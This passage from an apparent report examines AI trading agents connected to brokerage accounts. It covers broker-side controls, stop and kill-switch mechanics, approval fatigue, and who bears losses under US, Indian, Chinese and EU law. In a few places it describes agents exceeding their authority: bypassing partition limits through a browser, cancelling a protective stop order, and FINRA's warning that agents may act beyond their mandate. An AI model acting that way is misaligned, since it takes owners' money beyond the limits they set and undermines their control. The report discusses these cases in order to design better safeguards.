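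Brokers' own examples blur the difference between limits an agent is told to follow and limits the broker enforces. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* suggests telling an agent to close any stock position that falls 15 percent below its purchase price. This instruction limits losses only while the agent is running, checks the price and does as it was told. Interactive Brokers enforces other limits itself. Agents trade in a separate "AI Partition" that the customer funds with cash, and they cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. The company also slows down the orders that agents send.

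Public's agents fall between the two. The customer describes a strategy, the AI asks about missing details, and the customer approves the resulting automated plan. According to Public's *Agents* help pages, an approved plan runs the same way every time, but the conversation that produces it does not. A cap in the plan is therefore much more dependable than one in a prompt, as long as the customer checks that the AI recorded it correctly. One example in Public (2026) is harder to check, because a rise in market volatility starts an agent that pursues a broader goal and leaves the details to the AI.

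The agent must also be unable to turn off or bypass an enforced limit. Trading tools from the crypto exchange Kraken wait for an acknowledgment before dangerous actions, but anyone who starts the software can turn this off with an option. Interactive Brokers warns that an AI agent working through a web browser has full control of the account and is not bound by the partition's limits.

### Controls at Robinhood, Public and Composer

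Of the three services, Robinhood leaves the most to AI, because it lets a language model choose each trade. SoFi contrasts Composer with tools that allow this.

| Control | Robinhood | Public | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding limit | Separate account | Amounts in the plan | Amount invested in the strategy |
| Cap on one stock | None listed | Customer can put one in the plan | Set by the strategy's weights |
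| Daily loss limit on the whole account | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Approval | Each trade, by default for in-app agents | Once, for the plan | Once, for the strategy |
| Stopping | One tap to disconnect | Instant pause or deletion | Sale of part or all of the strategy, at set times |
| Borrowing | Possible under the employee-test terms | On by default if the account allows it | Used if available when cash runs short |

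Robinhood's strongest control is the separate account. Finder reports that the agent also can't transfer crypto out of the account or place options orders that combine several contracts. But a customer who wants no more than 20 percent in one company has to rely on instructions to the agent or approve each trade. Approval is on by default for agents built in the app, but customers who connect outside agents were still waiting for it in November 2026. Robinhood's agentic credit card had firmer controls from the start. The May announcement included a spending limit and manual approval for every purchase.

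Public's help pages don't describe a separate account for agents, and agents can move money between a customer's accounts. Public's software checks buying power before each order, but buying power can include borrowed money. Agents use margin by default in accounts that have it, though customers can switch this off for each agent. Customers also have to consider their agents' combined positions, because two agents with separate plans that each allow $2,000 in the same stock can put $4,000 into it. In March, Public still listed automated stop-losses as coming soon.

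Once a plan is active, Public does not warn the customer before a trade or wait for confirmation, according to its *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*. The customer can edit, pause or delete an agent at any time and gets a notification of every transaction.

Composer promises in *What is Trade with AI?* that customers review and confirm each strategy, which it calls a "symphony", before it runs. According to Composer's *Trading Period*, all automated stock trading on normal days happens between 3:45 and 4:00 p.m. Eastern Time, and customers can't place new orders then. Someone who decides at 3:46 to leave a strategy has to wait until one minute after the market next opens, which is almost 18 hours, or nearly three days on a Friday. Earlier in the trading day, customers can sell a whole strategy immediately.

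The schedule also limits what a rule can do. If a strategy has a rule to sell after a 5 percent fall, and the fall comes at 10 a.m., the sale waits until the afternoon. Customers can't sell a single holding either, because they can sell only part or all of a strategy, according to Composer's *How does Direct Trading work?* An investor who wanted to keep the strategy but sell the carmaker's shares would have to edit the rules.

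Composer also has a connector that lets a language model rebalance strategies and place single trades, so the fixed rules no longer limit everything the AI can do. Composer advises customers never to set the trading tools to "Always Allow". This safeguard depends on a setting in the AI company's app.

One broker in Finder's comparison offers tighter limits. Customers can cap the size and value of orders and choose which symbols an agent may trade, but the broker offers no separate account and requires confirmation of every order.

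### A 5 percent stop and a 12 percent fall

Suppose the agent now puts its $10,000 into five chipmakers, with $2,000 in each, exactly the 20 percent cap. The investor has also set a daily loss stop, so the broker sells everything if the account falls 5 percent below the previous day's close, to $9,500.

Bad news about the chip industry comes out overnight, and all five stocks open 12 percent lower.

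| Point | Account value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | $10,000 | $0 |
| Level that triggers the stop | $9,500 | $500 |
| First price in the morning | $8,800 | $1,200 |

The stop worked as designed, but the investor lost $1,200 instead of $500 because nobody traded at the prices in between. According to the financial app Revolut, a sell stop order becomes a market order once the price falls to the stop level, and then takes the next available price. A stop-limit order adds a minimum price. With a minimum 6 percent below the previous close, the order would not have sold at the open, and the investor would still own shares worth $8,800.

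The position cap failed because the agent bought the maximum allowed in each of five chipmakers, whose shares fall together. A cap of 40 percent on any one industry would have limited the chipmaker holdings to $4,000 and the loss from their fall to $480.

The funding cap still holds if the agent can't borrow or sell short. Shares can't fall below zero, so it can lose at most $10,000, or 20 percent of the investor's $50,000. If the agent had borrowed another $10,000 to buy more of the same shares, the loss that morning would have been $2,400, and a fall of more than half would have cost more than the deposit. Losses on short sales have no upper limit, because a share price can rise indefinitely. Automatic top-ups also defeat the cap by giving the agent more money to lose.

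A daily loss limit resets every morning. If the agent loses 5 percent on each of ten days, a $10,000 account shrinks to 0.95¹⁰ of its original value, or about $5,990, without ever exceeding the daily limit. Adding a drawdown limit at 15 percent below the account's peak would stop the agent on the fourth day, when the total loss reached $1,500.

### Disconnecting is not selling

The broker holds the shares in the investor's name, and the agent only has permission to send orders. Disconnecting the agent removes that permission but leaves the shares in the account, still rising and falling with the market. If the investor in the example disconnects the agent at the open and does nothing else, they still own $8,800 of chipmaker shares.

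Interactive Brokers warns that revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. It limits autonomous agents to orders that expire at the end of the day, so a forgotten order lasts hours rather than months.

Disconnecting an agent can even remove a protection. If the agent was watching prices with instructions to sell after a 15 percent fall, it will no longer make that sale. Option Omega's *Trade Management*, the guide to a platform for automated options trading, describes one kind of pause that stops all activity and leaves open trades unmanaged, and another that blocks new trades but keeps managing the exits from existing ones. A stop order that the broker already holds would remain after a disconnection, which is a good reason to place one there. However, an agent that can cancel orders could cancel it while still connected.

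When an agent stops with a position still open, Coinrule, a platform for automated crypto trading, labels it "Stopped — position open" and tells users never to delete it. Deleting it would leave the position on the exchange unmonitored and permanently erase the trade log, which the owner might need in a dispute. Coinrule recommends closing the position, waiting for confirmation and then stopping the agent, which makes sense when the platform itself does the closing. But an owner who thinks an agent has gone wrong should disconnect it first so that it can't buy again, then cancel pending orders in the broker's own app and decide what to sell.

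Selling everything at once is not always right. The investor may owe tax on gains and will lose money to the wide gaps between buying and selling prices in small stocks. Even an ordinary sale can raise less than requested at first. Composer's *Understanding Remaining Sell Amounts* gives an example in which a customer asks for $1,000, gets $990, and has to wait until the next trading period for the last $10. A kill switch should therefore come with two separate buttons, one to cancel all orders and one to sell all holdings, and should show clearly which of the three the investor has pressed.

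### Approving every order

In June 2026, Interactive Brokers required customers to approve every order (Chmiel, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*). It has since added autonomous trading for customers who first approve at least 10 trades of $100 or more over two weeks. These approvals give customers some practice but little evidence of the agent's reliability. If 2 percent of an agent's orders are seriously wrong, there is an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) that 10 independent orders will include no serious errors.

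Carefully approving five orders a day, at two minutes each, takes 42 hours over a year of 252 trading days. If the agent earns 6 percentage points above cash on $10,000, the owner gets $600 for those hours, or about $14 an hour. One person can't review every order if the agent trades much more often. The employee-test terms for Robinhood's agent allowed automated tasks to run every minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day. Reviewing one order from each run would take 13 hours, twice the length of the trading day.

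People also stop reading messages they see repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing of a warning and kept falling after that. Approval screens for trades look much alike, and most of the orders are probably fine, so an owner has little reason to look closely at the fiftieth. Approving by reflex is worse than having no approval step if it leads the owner to set looser limits.

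Crypto trades all night, so an order that the agent proposes at 3 a.m. may be out of date by the time the owner wakes. An approval should therefore set a maximum price, such as "up to 60 shares at no more than $25.50", and expire after a few minutes. If the owner doesn't answer, the safe default for a purchase is to do nothing, but failing to make a sale meant to limit a loss may be expensive. The owner could let the agent sell without approval but require approval for purchases. That rule would also have allowed the carmaker sale, so the owner would need to list shares that the agent may not sell.

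A better arrangement requires approval only for unusual orders, such as the first purchase of a company's shares or anything above $1,000. If one order in ten needs approval, the owner spends about four hours a year on approvals instead of 42, and each request stands out. The owner can check whether an order fits the mandate without understanding the model. Judging whether the trade is a good idea is much harder, and approval adds little there unless the owner has information that the agent lacks.

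### People who change what the algorithm does

Some control over an algorithm can make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a standardized math test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and were told that the model missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, about a third chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, about three quarters did.

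In a second experiment, about as many participants used the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 points as when they could adjust them by up to 10. Participants who could modify the forecasts also did better on average, because more of them used a model that was more accurate than they were.

This supports allowing small adjustments when an investor has a good system. Letting the owner exclude three companies, or move each holding by up to 2 percent of the account, does little harm and may keep them from abandoning the system after a bad month. But the experiment used a model worth following. Participants who could make changes were also more satisfied and thought better of the model, so a provider could use a nearly useless slider to keep customers in a bad strategy. People also don't always insist on control, since adoption in the lemonade game jumped when an autopilot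 became available.

Investors seem to do worse when they make larger changes. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a robo-adviser for peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to each other online. Investors adjusted how much they used the robo-adviser based on its recent performance, and these adjustments often led to worse results.

In *Adding Your Two Cents May Cost You a Lot Over the Long Term* (2012), the fund manager Joel Greenblatt compared two groups of his firm's clients, whose shares came from the same formula. One group let the firm trade automatically, while the other picked shares from the formula's list and chose when to trade. Over two years, the automatic accounts gained 84.1 percent after expenses and the self-managed ones 59.4 percent, while the S&P 500 gained 62.7 percent. Greenblatt's firm sold the service, the clients chose their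 own group, and two years is a short period, so the 25-point gap may exaggerate how much interfering reduced returns. Still, the result fits the behavior of the French robo-advice clients, who were less likely to follow recommendations when markets fell.

Neither study involved a neural network or a language-model agent, and in both, investors were second-guessing a method that worked reasonably well. The studies show that overruling a system because of its latest results is risky, but they are not evidence against stopping an agent that has bought something its mandate forbids.

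### What a loss limit costs and what it saves

The argument that control harms returns applies to limits too, because a stop sells shares that may recover. The cost depends heavily on what the agent owns. For example, an owner might have a $10,000 account with an expected return 6 percentage points a year above cash. If the owner sells everything each time the stop triggers, waits a day and buys it all back, at a cost of 0.2 percent of the amount traded, each trigger costs $38 in trading and about $2 in missed return.

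A portfolio of five chipmakers' shares might have a volatility of 40 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent a day. If prices moved smoothly and followed the bell curve, the account would hit the 5 percent limit on about 12 days a year. The stop would cost about $480, most of the $600 that the owner hoped to earn. At a volatility of 20 percent, closer to that of a broad share index, the same limit would almost never trigger, so spreading the money across industries would control risk more cheaply than a tight stop. Real markets have more very bad days than the bell curve predicts, but the difference in how often the limit triggers is still large.

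How much the stop saves depends on why the account is losing money. After an ordinary market fall, selling raises the expected return only if the fall tends to continue. But when an agent malfunctions, stopping it can prevent large losses. Suppose a faulty agent buys and sells the whole of a $10,000 account every minute, losing 0.4 percent in trading costs each time even though prices stay still. It reaches the 5 percent limit after 13 minutes. Without a limit it would lose about $7,900 by the end of the day, so the stop saves roughly $7,400.

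With the five chipmakers, a stop costs $480 a year, which is worth paying only if the owner expects such a malfunction at least once every 15 years or so. With the less volatile account, the stop costs almost nothing and is clearly worth having. A limit on daily orders would catch the same fault sooner and would never trigger a sale after a market fall.

### Controls that need no understanding of the model

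An investor doesn't need to know anything about the model to set a funding cap, a list of permitted assets, a ban on borrowing, position and industry caps, or a limit on the number of orders. The same is true of canceling orders and selling holdings. The limits apply equally to the small momentum network and the largest language model, and they still apply after retraining. To set them, the investor does need to understand the account, including whether it has margin and which shares tend to fall together.

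A loss stop also works with any model, but its effectiveness depends on market conditions, and the real loss may be more than double the figure on the screen.

Other controls, such as editing an agent's instructions to correct a recurring mistake or overriding a single trade on its merits, depend on knowing how the system behaves. If a drawdown limit stops an agent that never broke its mandate, the owner needs to know the conditions in which the strategy usually loses money to decide whether to switch it back on.

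## Who must explain, supervise and pay for losses under the law

When limits fail to prevent a loss, the law decides who bears it. Suppose a customer connects an AI company's agent to a $10,000 brokerage account and tells it to keep no more than 20 percent in any one company. The agent applies the limit to each purchase rather than to the total holding. It buys $2,000 of a carmaker's shares three times and leaves the other $4,000 in cash. The shares then fall 30 percent, and the customer loses $1,800. If the agent had made only the first purchase, the customer would have lost $600, so the error cost $1,200.

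The $600 is ordinary market risk, which investors bear everywhere. The dispute is over the $1,200, which the customer might claim from the broker that carried out the orders or from the AI company that supplied the agent. Either could reply that the customer chose the agent and wrote the instruction.

A robo-adviser that made the same mistake would have much less room to dispute liability, because it chose the shares and owed duties to the client. The table compares what four jurisdictions require when a firm provides the system.

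| | Explanation | Disclosure | Control | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Firm must be able to justify its recommendations | Costs, conflicts and other important facts | Supervision and automatic checks on orders | Usually arbitration |
| India | Provider of a hidden algorithm keeps a research report | All charges | Exchange approves each algorithm and can halt it | Broker handles complaints |
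| China | Firm reports the model's main logic to the regulator | The algorithm's defects and risks | Account limits and human intervention | Firm pays for losses from its violations or mismanagement |
| European Union | Firm states why its advice suits the client | Costs, conflicts and risks | Testing, limits and records for algorithmic trading | Complaint to the firm, then an out-of-court body or a court |

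None of them gives an investor a general right to learn why a model sold a particular stock.

### Best-interest and fiduciary duties in the United States

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a US broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. An investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, explains how these duties create a need for explainability. A broker has to show that it weighed the costs, the customer's circumstances and the reasonable alternatives, which will be hard if it can't say what led its AI tool to pick a stock. The firm also can't blame the tool, because the law treats the recommendation as the firm's own.

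This duty requires a firm to have good reasons for a recommendation, which it can have without tracing every calculation in a network. A human professional who checks the recommendation against the client's finances can supply reasons that don't depend on how the model works. A rationale the model generated for its own recommendation would be much weaker support.

These duties apply only when somebody has given advice, though. When the customer's agent sends an order, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. The broker must still seek the best available terms for the trade, and the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. But a $2,000 purchase of a well-known company's shares, with enough cash in the account, doesn't look like an error. The broker never saw the 20 percent cap, which existed only in the agent's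 instructions. The customer would have a far better claim if they had set the cap in the broker's software and it had let all three orders through.

A broker is also in a weaker position if it builds the agent into its app and offers a short menu of models, as Robinhood now does. The broker can still call the model a third party's product, but the customer found it in the broker's app.

The AI company's duties depend on whether it is legally a broker or an adviser. Debevoise notes that a developer could be a broker if its tool helps carry out trades for others, and an adviser if it is in the business of giving securities advice for pay. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal investment advice need not register as advisers. Advice from an agent that reads one person's holdings and picks trades for them is hard to call impersonal. The company could argue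 that it sells a general-purpose model and that the customer turned it into a trader.

In April 2026, the SEC's staff issued a statement on software for trading crypto assets. According to McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces*, the staff distinguished providing an interface from performing a broker's functions, such as exercising discretion and routing orders. A trading agent exercises discretion, but the statement covers only certain crypto interfaces and is the staff's view, not a rule.

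If the AI company is an adviser, misreading a plain instruction could breach its duty of care. If it isn't, the customer has to rely on contract or negligence. AI companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service, and US courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The customer may therefore have the weakest claim against the company whose model made the mistake.

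### What a disclaimer can and can't do

Robinhood's terms put the risk of an outside agent's orders on the customer. US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with the main statutes on brokers and advisers, so a firm that owes a best-interest or fiduciary duty can't escape that duty by having the customer agree to waive it.

A disclaimer can still help the firm show that it never owed the duty. If the customer confirmed in a document that they chose the agent themselves and that the broker doesn't recommend or supervise it, the broker can use that document as evidence that it gave no advice. The customer will also find it harder to argue that they didn't know an agent could misread instructions. But a general warning about agents is a weak defence when the broker's own limit failed, because the customer relied on something the broker had promised to do.

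Few people would go to court over $1,200. Brokers' contracts usually send disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. A single arbitrator decides claims of $50,000 or less, usually from documents alone, so the customer needs a good record of the trading decision. The law doesn't guarantee one. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reported in July that US regulators had not decided whether brokers must keep AI prompts and outputs as records. If the customer used an outside agent, the AI company probably has the prompt that shows the misreading, and brokers' recordkeeping rules don't apply to that company unless it is also a broker.

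### Thirteen questions for the SEC

In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive analytics, including AI. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using this technology to steer investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals. Any future action would need a new proposal, according to the SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

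The rule would not have helped with the $1,200, because the agent in the example had no conflict of interest and made a mistake. It would matter more for an app that nudges customers toward frequent trading.

On June 23, 2026, House Democrats asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to return to the subject. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), has seven names on it, although the next day's press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists eight members. Several of the letter's 13 questions closely fit the case of the misread mandate. The lawmakers asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, what liability AI developers have, and when a developer must register. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding and position size, approval procedures, transaction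 logs or a process for customer disputes. Other questions covered false or manipulated information, the sale of customers' data, and the danger that similar agents will all trade the same way. Their last question was whether Congress needs to pass new legislation.

The lawmakers requested written answers by July 31. In *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the blogger elmerdata.ai (2026) had found no public reply by August 13. The silence may not mean much, because the signers belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately.

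In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins had already said that firms are responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use those tools. This principle settles who is responsible for a robo-adviser. But elmerdata.ai points out that it is unclear who deployed a connected agent, because the broker supplied the account, a developer supplied the model, and the customer connected the two.

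### FINRA's advice to brokers

FINRA has written more about AI agents than the SEC has, but its advice is about agents that brokers use themselves. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may exceed their authority and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms developing agents consider where a person should review the work, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict it. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. These are sensible parts of a decision record, but they are only suggestions, and the report's discussion of agents gives no advice on customers' own agents.

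*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a blog post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists trade execution agents among the types of agents that brokers are starting to explore. The post repeats that existing rules apply and creates no new ones.

FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions include keeping detailed activity logs, giving someone clear authority to shut an agent down, and denying agents access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. In Almazora's account, this advice again concerns firms' own use of AI and does not mention customers' agents.

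FINRA suggests that brokers keep their own agents away from trading systems, yet some of the same brokers invite customers to connect agents whose purpose is to trade. The difference is defensible, because a faulty agent inside the firm could reach every customer's account, while a connected agent can trade only in its owner's. But the owner, who lacks a broker's compliance staff and engineers, is far less able to supervise it.

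### India's split between open and hidden algorithms

India has gone furthest in writing rules for the algorithms that private investors use. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (February 4, 2025), a circular from the regulator SEBI, sorts them by whether users can see how they work. Users can read and reproduce the logic of a "white box" algorithm, but not that of a "black box". The provider of a black box has to register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider has to register it again as a new algorithm and write a new report.

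The circular requires the provider to confirm to the exchanges that the report exists, but not to give it to customers. Zerodha's *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025), a broker's guide, says the provider publishes the report, which goes further than the circular's text. A qualified person must write down the method and a regulator can ask to see it, so India's approach to hidden logic is closer to supervising a fund manager than to explaining the method to the investor.

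The other controls apply to open and hidden algorithms alike. The broker needs an exchange's permission for each algorithm and for every later change to it. Each order carries an identifier, so an exchange can trace it to its algorithm and use a kill switch on that algorithm alone. This protects the market from a runaway program, but an exchange that doesn't know a customer's mandate can't tell that three ordinary purchases broke that mandate. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the National Stock Exchange (NSE) also bars algorithms from sending market orders, so each of their orders needs a price limit.

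The rules took more than a year to take full effect. SEBI set August 1, 2025 as the start date, then moved it to October 1 after brokers and vendors asked for more time. On September 30, SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready begin the next day and gave the others a series of deadlines. Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail customers for this kind of trading from January 5, 2026. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026.

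The most useful part of India's rules is how they assign responsibility. The broker is the principal and the algorithm's provider is legally its agent, so the broker alone has to handle customers' complaints. The NSE also requires providers' strategies to run on the broker's servers, so the broker answers for software that it can inspect and stop. If an approved provider's algorithm misread the 20 percent cap, the customer could complain to the broker, which couldn't send them to the provider instead. The circular doesn't promise that the customer would get the $1,200 back.

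Investors who write their own algorithms need to register an algorithm only if it sends orders faster than a threshold, which the NSE sets at 10 a second, and they may share it only with close family. Under the NSE's guidance, they keep any profit and bear any loss, while the broker remains responsible for its risk controls.

A connected language-model agent fits neither group well. Its owner typed a sentence in English and wrote no algorithm. If the AI company counts as the provider, it would have to run the agent on the broker's servers and describe logic that can change with each prompt. It might also have to register the agent again when it updated the model. Read strictly, the rules seem to leave little room for a general-purpose agent that runs on the AI company's own computers. If an exchange treated the customer as the author anyway, the customer would bear the whole $1,800.

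### China's Article 23

In April 2018, China's central bank and three other agencies issued guidance on asset management that covers AI in Article 23. A firm needs a license to give investment advice with AI, and companies outside the financial sector may not use AI to manage assets beyond what they are permitted to do.

A financial institution that manages money with AI must report the model's main parameters and the main logic of its asset allocation to the regulator. It must also warn investors about the algorithm's inherent defects and the risks of using it, keep a record of what the system does, and monitor each account's positions and risk limits. If similar algorithms, programming errors or poor use of data lead to herd behavior that threatens the market, the institution must intervene manually and, if necessary, change or shut down the system.

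The regulator therefore learns how the model works, and the customer is told how it can fail, which is more useful to a private investor than full transparency would be. But "main logic" is broad enough to cover either a useful account of when the strategy loses money or a paragraph about diversification, and the article doesn't require anyone to explain an individual trade.

The transition period for the guidance as a whole ended in 2021, and Article 23 appears to remain in force. China has since added rules for the trading itself. Since October 2024, investors who trade stocks through programs have had to report their accounts, funds, type of strategy and software before they start trading.

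Article 23 explicitly requires an institution to compensate investors for losses it causes by breaking the rules or managing improperly. If a licensed firm's own agent had bought three times the permitted amount, the customer would have a good argument for recovering the $1,200. An unlicensed AI company could be breaking the law by offering the service at all. But when customers set up a general-purpose agent on their own, no institution is managing the money, and the article doesn't clearly require anyone to cover the losses.

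### Suitability and data protection in the European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to check that the advice or portfolio suits the client. They must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses. Retail clients who receive advice also get a written statement of why it suits them. Under EU rules, automating any of this doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. However, the written statement explains only why a portfolio suits the client, not why a neural network selected one carmaker's shares over another's.

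ESMA (2024) confirmed that these duties cover firms that use AI for retail clients. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues initial guidance for firms using AI in investment services* (2024) summarizes the risks listed in the statement, which include opaque decision-making and over-reliance on AI by both firms and clients. FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services* adds that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

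As in the US, a firm has fewer duties when it only carries out orders. A broker usually doesn't have to assess suitability before executing a client's own order for ordinary listed shares. If the law treats the agent's three purchases as the client's own orders, the broker had no duty to assess whether they suited the client.

In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators on algorithmic trading, covering testing, order controls and outsourcing. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and approve and record the change, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that the briefing keeps a firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others and extends expectations about explainability to AI. A broker therefore can't blame the vendor of a trading model it bought.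 But these duties apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm, not to private customers, and a broker that merely passes on orders from a customer's agent has some basis for arguing that the algorithm isn't its own.

Data-protection law may offer investors more protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but even then the person can usually ask for human review and contest the decision. A related right entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied in a way the person can understand,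 and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

An investor would have trouble using this right. Selling $500 of shares probably isn't significant enough to qualify, although losing someone's retirement savings might be. The right also concerns how a company used personal data. If a robo-adviser chose a cautious portfolio for a client because of their age and income, the client could ask how those data affected the choice. The momentum and volatility of the carmaker's shares aren't personal data, so the law does much less to help an investor find out why the system sold.

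The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not investment advice. Article 86 can give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system refuses them a loan, but not when an agent loses their savings. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay and simplify the act's duties, and did not add investment advice to the list.

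The EU's new product liability law would not cover the $1,200 loss in the example. The law includes software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, but it makes manufacturers pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. The customer's remaining option is a claim under the contract with the AI company. European consumers have some protection here because courts can refuse to enforce an unfair term that excludes a business's liability for performing badly. The customer would still have to prove that the agent, and not an ambiguous instruction, caused the loss.

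### *Tyndaris v VWM*

The best-known lawsuit over losses from AI-run trading never produced a ruling on who is responsible for the losses. VWM, an investment company owned by Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li, hired the fund manager Tyndaris to trade with a system called K1. K1 estimated investors' mood from news and social media and used the estimates to trade US stock index futures. The account was worth $2.5 billion, including borrowed money, so Li was far from a typical retail investor.

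K1 lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris later sued its client, VWM, in the High Court in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million. VWM argued that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how thoroughly it had been tested. Tyndaris denied misleading VWM. The case reportedly settled before trial.

The claim concerned what people had said about the system before VWM invested. VWM could argue that a salesperson had misled it without showing which input had caused a losing trade or that a computer could be at fault. This route is often easier for a client who can't see inside a model, because presentations and emails are simpler to interpret than a network's weights.

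The customer whose mandate was misread may not be able to bring a claim like VWM's. An AI company that sells a general-purpose model may have promised nothing about trading, and the broker warned that agents make mistakes. VWM could also sue a manager who had chosen the system and charged for running it. Expert witnesses are worth paying for in a dispute over $23 million, but not in one over $1,200.

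### Relying on existing law

Atkins argues against a special regime for AI by comparing AI to the telegraph, the ticker tape and electronic trading, each of which seemed at first to need wholly new safeguards. Rules written for a specific technology go out of date. When electronic trading spread in the 1990s, the SEC handled it through case-by-case letters for several years, and understood what it was regulating by the time it wrote a rule.

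SEBI, India's securities regulator, designed its circular for algorithms whose logic is stable and can be described in a report. Brokers needed two postponements to prepare, and by the time the circular applied to everyone, people could trade through agents that work out what to do from a one-sentence instruction. Duties of care and loyalty avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the software works, so a robo-adviser that replaces its fixed rules with a neural network owes its clients the same duties as before.

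There is also a case for leaving some losses with customers. If brokers had to refund every trade that departed from an instruction, a customer could write a vague mandate, keep the gains and claim refunds for the losses. Other customers would pay for this through fees. If one account in 50 lost 12 percent of its value to a misreading each year, as in the example, refunds alone would cost 0.24 percent of all accounts' value, or $24 a year on a $10,000 account. Investigating the claims might well cost more than the refunds.

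### The case for new rules

Existing duties fall on the firm that gave the advice or ran the system. With a connected agent, there may be no such firm, and courts may take a long time to decide who is responsible because most individual losses are too small to litigate. Elmerdata.ai argues that companies meanwhile settle the question through their terms of service, and that the industry may come to treat those terms as normal before a regulator proposes anything. US banking regulators have left a similar gap. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, they replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version.

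The argument for new rules is therefore much stronger for connected agents than for managed services, and stronger for control and records than for explanation. Nobody can reliably produce a true account of a network's reasoning, so if a rule required one for every trade, providers would probably comply with fluent rationales. By contrast, several of the safeguards in the House letter are ordinary software. A regulator could require brokers to enforce numerical limits that customers set, and require both companies to keep their parts of the decision record and hand them over in a dispute. Neither rule would specify a technology or model, so Atkins's objection is weaker against them.

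Such rules would also make responsibility easier to assign. In the example, the broker's software would have had to reject the second $2,000 purchase. If it accepted the order, the customer could prove the broker's error with a copy of the setting and three trade confirmations, and claim the $1,200 without anyone having to explain the model.
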